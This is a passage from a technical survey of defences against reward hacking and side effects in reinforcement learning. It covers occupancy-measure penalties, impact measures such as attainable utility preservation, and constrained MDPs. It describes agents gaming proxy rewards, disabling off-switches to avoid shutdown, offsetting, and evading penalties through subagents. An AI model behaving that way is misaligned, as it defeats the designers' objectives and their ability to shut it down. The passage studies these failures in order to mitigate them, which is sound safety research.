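| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

These returns are comparable with each other but not with the earlier table, since even the base policies score differently in the two papers.

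The worst-case method achieved a higher true return than the base policy in all five environments. This is the best evidence so far that a designer can tune such a penalty without knowing the true reward. In the tomato environment, the method chose r = 0.4 even though r = 0.2 had a better worst case, but r = 0.2 would also have beaten the base policy, by 7.79 to 5.96.

ORPO, helped by its better-informed settings, had the higher true return in three environments. In the pandemic environment, its true return fell below the base policy's, which counts as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The best pandemic result, −9.90, came from a variant of the worst-case method that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

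The worst-case columns use a scale on which the base policy scores 0 and the reward has a standard deviation of 1. They leave out visits to state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. The newer method does far better than ORPO in four environments and slightly better in the tomato environment. But when the researchers trained ORPO's density-ratio estimator for longer, ORPO reached −1.09 in that environment and beat the newer method.

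All of these worst cases are negative, which is a more serious problem than the comparison suggests. The base policy's worst case is 0, so an agent that maximised the worst case could never do worse than that. The trained agents improved on the base policy's true return, but the theory doesn't guarantee any of those improvements.

The variant with known features comes closer to a guarantee. Its worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's own features is +0.20 in the traffic environment and +0.65 in the pandemic environment. Over weighted sums of the true reward's features, which include commute time and political cost, the worst case falls to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee fails when the true reward contains a feature that the proxy left out.

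### What happens as r varies

The researchers also trained policies with both methods at all nine values of r in four environments, using the formula above to convert each r into a coefficient for ORPO. The table shows how many of the nine values gave a higher true return than the base policy's.

| Environment | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
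| Glucose | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The worst-case method is thus at least as sensitive to a badly chosen r as ORPO is. In the glucose environment, its true return ranges from −169 thousand at r = 0.1 to −33 thousand at r = 0.8. At r = 0.1, the method did worse than the base policy in all four environments. Since a low r should be the cautious choice, this again suggests that training failed.

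The paper recommends starting from a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, when a designer knows nothing about the correlation. This advice is based on the traffic and tomato results. The same values give a true return of about −19 in the pandemic environment and about −115 thousand in the glucose environment, both far below the base policy. Comparing worst cases across several values of r would have been much more useful to a designer.

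ORPO's failure in the tomato environment is puzzling because *Correlated Proxies* reports much higher true returns for what should be the same method and environment. ORPO's true return was below 1 for every coefficient between 0.021 and 0.050, but the paper reports 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05, so the two sets of results can't both be typical.

Another test scored trained policies in the traffic and pandemic environments on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each level of correlation. The worst-case method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The differences between methods shrank as the correlation fell.

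### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that a penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop the agent from learning the intended behaviour. They compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy, which served as the base policy, was trained in a copy of the environment without the hack. The hacking policy was trained on the proxy reward, and the oracle on the true reward. They scored each policy by its proxy return minus λ times its divergence from the frozen policy, and tested whether any positive λ would give the oracle the highest score.

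Suppose the oracle's proxy return is 1 higher than the frozen policy's, at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy's is 10 higher, at a divergence of 5. The oracle scores higher than the frozen policy only if λ is below 1. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if 4λ is above 9, which means λ is above 2.25. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. In general, when the hack has the higher proxy return, a suitable λ exists only if the oracle gains more proxy return per unit of divergence than the hack does.

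The next table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues tried two ways of making the policies random. Softmax policies choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value. The other policies take the action with the highest estimated value, but act at random 5% of the time.

| Gridworld | Hack | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | 5% random, √χ² | 5% random, KL |
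|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Repeatedly pressing a tile that pays a spurious +5 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a punished shortcut when no supervisor is present | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | Using a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flipping a switch so that rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

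In Rocks and Diamonds, the oracle did not rank first at any penalty weight. The other results depend heavily on how the policies randomise. Box Moving went from 0% to 60% and Absent Supervisor from 100% to 40% when the randomisation changed.

An important limitation of the test is that it ranks three finished policies, none of which trained under the penalty. An agent that did might find a fourth policy that improves on the frozen policy without hacking, even if it didn't match the oracle. The pandemic agents in *Correlated Proxies* did roughly that. The test could also err in the other direction, since a λ that is suitable for these three policies might still favour some other hack over the oracle. Suitable values may also differ from run to run, so a designer might not find one that works every time.

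Opryshko and colleagues propose a different defence. Their agent first learns to predict rewards from data that contain no hacking. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it leads to a policy that looks worse by the agent's current estimates. The method came close to the oracle's performance in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks.

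The method needs trusted data, though not a trusted policy. For the gridworlds, the data came from the safe copies of the environments, which were also enough to train the frozen policy. For the robots, data from random behaviour was enough because such behaviour rarely triggers the hacks. The method also needs a way to simulate the environment, and in Tomato Watering it works only if the simulation tracks which tomatoes are really wet. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

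A much simpler defence did almost as well. The researchers learned a reward model from the early data, stopped updating it, and let the agent keep training on its predictions. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Tomato Watering and in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. Most of these tasks are therefore weak tests of elaborate defences, because a reward model learned before the agent encounters the hack is good enough.

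### Two verdicts on tomatoes

In *Correlated Proxies*, the χ² occupancy penalty raised the tomato robot's true return from 5.86 to 9.17. Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty weight for their tomato task in at most 30% of runs. The two papers use different hacks, and only *Correlated Proxies* trained agents under the penalty, but the choice of base policy probably matters most.

*Correlated Proxies* trained its base policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random. A much better policy is therefore close by, since the agent only has to stop taking random actions. The random actions also take the base policy into states it would otherwise avoid, which keeps density ratios finite. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policy was trained without the bucket and transfers imperfectly to the full environment, so the oracle may be much further from it. Their only tomato variant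 with any successes used √χ² and policies with 5% random actions, and it was also the variant closest to the setup in *Correlated Proxies*.

The tomato result in *Correlated Proxies* is the least informative of its successes, because its base policy was trained on the true reward, and a designer who could do that would not need a proxy. The traffic and glucose results are better evidence, because their base policies imitate a driving model and an insulin controller, neither of which was trained on the true reward.

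## What do side-effect penalties look like as functions of the occupancy measure?

Occupancy regularisation needs a base policy that already does the task fairly well. Researchers who study side effects usually don't assume such a policy. Instead, they penalise the difference between what happens when the agent acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. Most of these penalties are linear in the occupancy measure, so they are reward functions and have the same weaknesses as other reward functions.

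### Baselines and deviations

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline state s' and a measure d of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t,a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and with a suitable β the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the time saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

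The starting-state baseline is the state the agent started in. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing only at its last step.

One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let reach(x,y) be the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The unreachability of the baseline is 1 − reach(s_t, s'_t). This equals 1 after any action that rules out a return, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states the agent might want to reach:

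d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(reach(s'_t, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0).

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R_1, …, R_N, which can be random. Let Q_i(s,a) be the highest expected discounted sum of R_i that an agent can get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

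Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|.

The agent's reward is the proxy reward minus λ times this penalty, usually after dividing the penalty by Σ_i Q_i(s,∅) to remove the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. The reasoning is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, so it probably interferes with the one the designer should have specified.

### Paying once or on every trip

Suppose that in the vase world, going around the vase counts as doing nothing, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each trip that starts with the vase intact. An agent that goes around can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that goes through collects 1. Without the rescaling, the penalty is therefore 9 for breaking the vase and 0 for everything else. The share of discounted time spent breaking the vase is 0.1t, where t is the position on the line segment of policies, so the total penalty is 0.9t.

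A designer could instead subtract 1 on every trip in state B, where the vase is already broken. The robot spends a share 0.9t of its time there, so this penalty also totals 0.9t. The two penalties differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of −10 for a broken vase.

With either penalty, the objective is 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.9λ)t. The robot never breaks the vase if λ is above 5/9, and breaks it on its first trip if λ is below that.

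The totals agree because of the flow equations. If doing nothing is always the best way to pursue an auxiliary reward, as it is here, a policy's total penalty is the best possible auxiliary return minus the policy's own auxiliary return. Attainable utility preservation therefore ranks policies as if the designer had added λ times the auxiliary reward to the proxy. Random auxiliary rewards rarely favour doing nothing in every state. When some other action is better for the auxiliary reward, the equivalence fails because the absolute value also penalises actions that make the auxiliary goal easier.

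### Which penalties are just reward functions?

The table compares several penalties in the vase world, with their weights set to 1.

| Penalty | What it depends on | Form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | State and action | Linear | 0.9t |
| Relative reachability, starting state | State and action | Linear | 0.5t |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | State and action | Linear | 0.05t |
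| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | State, action and baseline state | Linear in a larger MDP | 0.5t |
| Squared change in time with a broken vase | Whole occupancy measure | Convex | 0.81t² |

The first three penalties depend only on the current state and action when averaged over possible next states. This holds for attainable utility because Q_i depends on the environment and the auxiliary reward, but not on the policy being trained. Turner and colleagues point out that their penalised reward defines a new MDP, so the theorem on hackable pairs applies to the penalised proxy too.

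The inaction baseline is different because it changes over time. Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) notes that computing it requires knowing how many steps have passed. In a deterministic environment, adding the time to the state is enough to make the penalty linear. More generally, one can add the baseline state, which evolves as though the agent were doing nothing. The penalty is then a fixed function of the pair of states, but there can be up to |S|² pairs.

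Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular states. In a chaotic environment, even a harmless action eventually changes the weather, so the actual state becomes very different from the baseline state, but the probability of each kind of weather may hardly change. They propose using a divergence between the actual and baseline distributions over states as the penalty, though they knew of no implementation. Averaged over discounted time, these distributions are occupancy measures of states, and the standard divergences between them are convex. The χ² penalty also has this form, but its baseline is a competent base policy instead of inaction.

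A curved penalty can be too weak near the baseline. In the vase world, with the squared penalty and λ = 1, the robot still breaks the vase with probability 0.04 on each trip, so the vase is broken for 28% of discounted time. Raising λ reduces this share but never brings it to zero, because the proxy has a positive slope at t = 0, where the penalty's slope is zero.

### Attainable value is a furthest point

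Linear penalties can still contain geometric information, through the way the numbers in the penalty table are computed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent's options in a state s by its visit distributions. Each visit distribution lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state under one deterministic policy that starts from s. Multiplying it by (1−γ) gives an occupancy measure summed over actions. The optimal value of s under a reward R is the largest dot product f·R over all visit distributions f.

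On the rescaled return, a goal's attainable value is how far the polytope of runs from state s extends in the goal's direction. Convex geometry calls this the polytope's support function. Turner and colleagues do not use the term, but their formula for attainable utility preservation can be rewritten with support functions. Each action has its own polytope, which contains the occupancy measures of all runs that begin with that action. The penalty compares the chosen action's polytope with the polytope for doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences in how far they extend in each auxiliary direction, then multiplies the sum by 1/(1−γ) to undo the rescaling.

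In the vase world, the polytope for "around" reaches 1 in the direction of "vase intact". The polytope for "through" is the single point (0, 0.1, 0.9), which reaches 0.1 in that direction. The difference is 0.9, and multiplying it by 10 gives the penalty of 9.

Two polytopes that extend equally far in every direction are the same polytope, so a zero penalty for every possible goal would mean that the action had left the agent's options unchanged. A finite list of auxiliary rewards covers only a few directions, and it can also miss distant harm. Turner commented on Vika's post that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's optimal values.

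The geometry also explains why the penalty can be too small when effects are delayed. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. After doing nothing for one step, the agent can still disable the switch on the next, so its polytope extends almost as far as if it had disabled the switch at once. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1. Comparing with shutdown instead would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the value γ = 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use. They fix this with inaction rollouts, which predict what the agent could still achieve after doing nothing for several more steps.

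Because these polytopes describe only what the agent itself can do, the agent may evade the penalty by building a second agent, or subagent. Naiff and Goel (2023) report in *Low-impact agency* that this can evade a penalty on gaining abilities, but not a penalty on losing them. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, but with the inaction baseline it doesn't affect measures that describe the world instead of the agent's abilities.

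An agent may also gain by restricting its own future choices, because its later actions then change its options less. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes this incentive to the penalty's optimisation over the agent's own policies.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its attainable value averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. In the present notation,

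power(s) = E_R[(max_μ μ·R − (1−γ)R(s))/γ],

where μ ranges over the occupancy measures of runs from s, summed over actions.

Suppose each state of the vase world gets a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With the vase broken, the agent has no choice, and its power is 1/2. With the vase intact, the agent can keep the vase or break it, so its power is the expected maximum of two draws, or 2/3. Turner and colleagues obtain the same values for a terminal state and for a state with a choice of two permanent destinations.

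They prove that if the options at one state include a copy of the useful options at another, up to relabelling states, the first state has at least as much power for most reward distributions. "Most" means that, among the versions of a distribution made by permuting which states get which rewards, at least as many give the first state more power as give the second more power.

They also suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it reduces the available options. In the vase world, optimal policies show no such tendency, even though breaking the vase reduces power. Breaking it is optimal whenever state B has the higher reward, which happens half the time. An intact vase would need to offer more options for optimal policies to favor keeping it. The theorems concern optimal policies in finite MDPs, and designers do not pick rewards at random.

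A penalty on lost power alone would miss some side effects, because an action can destroy one option and create another of equal average value. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalising a loss of empowerment, a related measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. If the agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment might not change. Attainable utility preservation adds up the absolute change for each auxiliary reward, so gains on one can't cancel losses on another.

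### Interference

A penalty for changing the world can give an agent a reason to stop people from changing it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. They scored behaviour from 0 for taking the sushi off the belt to 1 for leaving it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0, because a world in which someone has eaten the sushi differs from the starting state. Agents penalised using the same measures with either inaction baseline scored close to 1.

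Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define an incentive to interfere as existing when, with the task reward set to zero, some policy gets more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. For a linear auxiliary reward, this incentive is absent only if the baseline's occupancy measure is a furthest point of Ω in the direction of that reward.

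Their smallest example has the same two-state structure as the vase world. Food is on the table in state I, and the state changes to B when someone eats it, which happens unless the agent takes the food away. The agent gets an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out a random future task, which is to reach either I or B. At γ = 0.9, the agent does best by keeping the food from the person unless the task of reaching B is at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching I.

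To fix this, they give credit for a future task only to the extent that the baseline policy would also have left it achievable. If the task takes n steps from the actual state and n' from the baseline state, the credit is γ^max(n,n'). In a deterministic environment, no policy can then earn more credit than the baseline policy, and the incentives match those of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

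The next table gives the average interferences per episode in the sushi grid and the average side effects per episode in the others. Reversibility rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase in path | Box near corner | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
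| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reversibility penalty fails when the task makes returning impossible, as collecting a coin does, because further side effects then add no penalty. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid. The neural network handled that grid but still caused about a third of the side effects of an unpenalised agent. The exact agents used the largest penalty weight that still earned full task reward. A designer could choose this weight without knowing the true reward.

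Randomness complicates the definition. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the penalty compares the actual room with an independently simulated one, then 9% of the time the vase is broken in the actual room but not in the simulated one, even if the agent does nothing. The agent can avoid this penalty by interfering with the person. Krakovna and colleagues would like both rooms to share the same random events, but see no clear way to arrange that outside a simulator.

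A divergence between occupancy measures is zero if the agent does nothing, so it creates no interference incentive under the original definition. But an agent could still interfere without penalty. If it stopped the person every time and knocked over the vase itself at the right moment in 10% of runs, the state probabilities would be the same as if it had done nothing.

### Offsetting works like a refund

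The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In another grid from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, which earns a reward. The agent can then return to the baseline, in which the vase breaks, by putting the vase back. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent put the vase back and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. All the penalties performed well with the stepwise baseline.

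Potential shaping shows how the two baselines differ. Suppose the penalty is 1 for every step that the world differs from the inaction baseline. At γ = 0.9, this is equivalent to a penalty of 9 when the difference arises and a reward of 9 when it disappears. An agent can get that reward by offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes an action once and gives no reward for undoing its effects. In the original vase world nobody can repair the vase, so the agent has no way to get the reward under either baseline.

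Letting the agent avoid a penalty by reversing its action is sometimes useful. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to do so. With the inaction baseline, closing the door avoids the penalty.

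Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete. An agent that earned a reward for each step the vase stayed intact would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. If the designer can't write such a reward, the baseline could restart from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward.

Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in rewarding completed states. A large enough reward may lead the agent to ignore side effects in those states, many tasks have no state that counts as completion, and a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider the problem of offsetting unsolved. Naiff and Goel suggest allowing offsetting only within a short window as a compromise, since people may have built plans around changes the agent made long ago.

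### From five grids to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five grids. Depending on the grid, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
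| The same, without a model for rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same, penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

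Penalizing absolute change matters for the off-switch because avoiding shutdown makes nearly every auxiliary goal easier, so a penalty on decreases alone does not discourage it. But an absolute penalty also discourages useful changes. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. In that case, these design choices would matter more than the use of random goals.

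The experiments used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate grid. The penalty weight λ had to be fairly small. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so after rescaling, the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns of cells, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs unrelated green cells. A single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects in all four tasks. The agent had 28%, 39%, 63% and about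 75% of the side effects of PPO, a standard training algorithm with no penalty. It earned 111% of PPO's reward in the second of these tasks, which also had randomly spawning cells, but less than PPO in the third.

In the three tasks without random spawning, a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state led to as few side effects as attainable utility, or fewer, though its agent earned less reward. With random spawning, that agent usually earned no reward, because the world changed whatever it did. Attainable utility's main advantage in SafeLife is therefore that it copes with a changing world. Increasing λ eventually made the attainable utility agent stop moving entirely. This comparison tested agents in the environments they had trained in. In a further experiment on one of the tasks, every episode used a new environment, and the attainable utility agent still caused fewer side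 effects than PPO.

### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty would therefore ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but don't know how to define it independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

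They also object that we can't tell much about whether an impact is bad from its size. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects that preference. Auxiliary rewards could encode which waste matters, but then the designer again has to specify values by hand.

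Later work has kept much of this framework. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid penalising one action several times. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) extends the concern from broken or unreachable objects to bystanders who lose power when an agent helps someone else. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects when evaluating a finished agent.

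Choosing λ remains difficult. A designer might start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The vase world has this jump at λ = 5/9. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary values with arbitrary scores and adjust λ during use. They raise it after bad outcomes and lower it after good ones, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target. Lindner and colleagues also interpret λ as the Lagrange multiplier for an implied limit on impact, and a designer could impose that limit directly.

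## Do constraints work better than penalties?

A designer who imposes a limit doesn't have to find the right penalty weight λ. The problem becomes a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one return while keeping others within limits. In the vase world, for example, a designer might allow the vase to be broken for at most 9% of discounted time, a figure that no fixed penalty for a broken vase makes the robot aim for.

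### A limit cuts the polytope

Let C_i(s,a) be the cost of kind i that the agent incurs by taking action a in state s, and let c_i be the limit on it. A constrained MDP asks for the μ in Ω that maximises Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a) subject to

Σ μ(s,a) C_i(s,a) ≤ c_i for every i.

This is still a linear programme, and the standard account is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each limit restricts Ω to one side of a hyperplane. To limit the share of time spent in a state, the designer sets the cost to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Density-constrained reinforcement learning uses limits of this kind.

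In the vase world, the share of time with a broken vase is 0.9t, so a 9% limit caps t at 0.1. Proxy return rises with t, so the best policy has t = 0.1, and the robot goes through with probability 1/91, or about 0.011, on each trip. The table compares this with a penalty applied to every trip that starts with the vase broken.

| Rule | p | Time with broken vase | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
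| Penalty below 0.556 | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Penalty above 0.556 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of exactly 5/9 | Any | 0–90% | 0.50–1.00 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Limit of 9% | 0.011 | 9% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The robot has to randomise because the limit cuts the polytope partway along an edge, which creates a new corner there, and only the original corners are deterministic policies. Each limit adds one equation to the earlier count that showed why those corners are deterministic. With n limits, some optimal μ has at most |S| + n nonzero entries, so if the agent visits every state, it needs at most n more actions than a deterministic policy.

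The best policy also depends on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP. If 5% of runs begin with the vase already broken, the robot has to lower p from 0.011 to about 0.005 to stay within the same limit. If more than 9% begin that way, no policy can satisfy the limit.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomised behaviour where they expect accountability, as they do of a self-driving car. But ruling out randomised behaviour leaves only "always around" in the vase world. In general, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The proof, which Szepesvári credits to Eugene Feinberg, turns a map of N places into an MDP and sets limits that a deterministic agent can meet only by returning to its starting place after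 exactly N moves. To do that, the agent must find a tour that visits every place once.

### The price of a limit

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to charge the agent for exceeding the limit and then adjust the charge. In the vase world, with a charge of λ, the objective is

L(t,λ) = 0.5 + 0.5t − λ(0.9t − 0.09).

This is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any λ of zero or more, the maximum of L over t is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because the penalty term never reduces L for a policy that respects the limit. That maximum is 1 − 0.81λ when λ is below 5/9, and 0.5 + 0.09λ when it is above. It is lowest at λ = 5/9, where it equals 0.55. The constrained optimum also has a return of 0.55, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

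Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds whenever rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. The result follows from the convexity of Ω, even though return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Let P(c) be the best return under a limit of c. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, the result satisfies the average of the two limits, and its return is the average of the two returns. So P at the average limit is at least the average of its values at the two limits, which makes P concave. A concave curve never rises above its tangent line, and the slope of the tangent at c is the multiplier that closes the gap.

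That slope is the rate at which return rises as the designer relaxes the limit. In the vase world, P(c) = 0.5 + 0.556c for any limit c up to 90%. The slope is therefore 0.556 whether the designer allows 5% or 50%, so a robot given only the slope could not determine which limit the designer had chosen.

Paternain and colleagues also show that the gap stays small for a neural network that can approximate any policy closely. But the gap can be large if the limit has to hold under a range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a nonzero gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single value. The averaging argument fails there because a memoryless policy that reproduces an average of two occupancy measures in one environment generally doesn't do so in another.

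### Why the right price is not enough

Szepesvári explains that even with a zero duality gap and the best multiplier λ, an ordinary agent trained on the proxy reward minus λ times the cost may not find the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum is optimal for this combined reward, but so are infinitely many other policies. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the agent may end up with one, even if every deterministic policy is worse than the constrained optimum or breaks the limit.

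He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings. She should still randomise evenly, because any other strategy would give Bob a reason to change his. In the vase world, every value of t scores the same when the penalty λ is 5/9. Only t = 0.1 gives no reason to change the penalty, which should rise if the vase is broken more often than the limit allows and can fall if it is broken less often.

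Szepesvári challenges Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The vase limit is a counterexample if the reward has to be a fixed function of state and action. The designer prefers "always around" to "always through", because "always through" violates the limit, but prefers a mixture with t = 0.1 to both. No fixed reward can produce this ranking, because expected return is linear in μ, so a mixture's return always lies between the returns of the two policies. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

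A curved penalty can make a policy inside the segment optimal. For example, a penalty of 3.09 times the square of the time with a broken vase makes t = 0.1 optimal. But to calculate that weight, the designer must know how much proxy return the robot gains from breaking the vase.

### Multipliers that oscillate

In practice, training methods adjust the policy and the multiplier together, raising λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Suppose the vase robot finds its best policy for the current λ in every round, and the designer then changes λ in proportion to how far the share of time with a broken vase is from the 9% limit. Going through puts the robot 81 percentage points over the limit, and going around puts it 9 points under. In the long run, the robot uses "always through" in one round out of ten and "always around" in the other nine.

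The average occupancy measure over these rounds equals the constrained optimum, t = 0.1, but the robot doesn't follow the policy that produces this optimum in any round. Averaging the action probabilities instead would give a policy with p = 0.1, which leaves the vase broken for more than five times as long as the limit allows.

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) saw the same behaviour in neural networks. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Averaging the network's weights doesn't help because its behaviour is not linear in those weights.

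They illustrate the cause with a game in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is (0, 0). If each player follows the slope of xy in their own variable, with step size η, x changes by −ηy and y by ηx. Each move is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step and the players spiral away from it.

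Their fix replaces each slope with twice the current slope minus the previous one. This "optimistic" update adjusts for where the other player is heading, which turns the spiral inwards. They prove that the update may not be enough if only one player uses it, so both players need it. They also prove that the final policy and multiplier converge to a solution when updates are made directly to occupancy measures, but for neural networks they have only experimental evidence.

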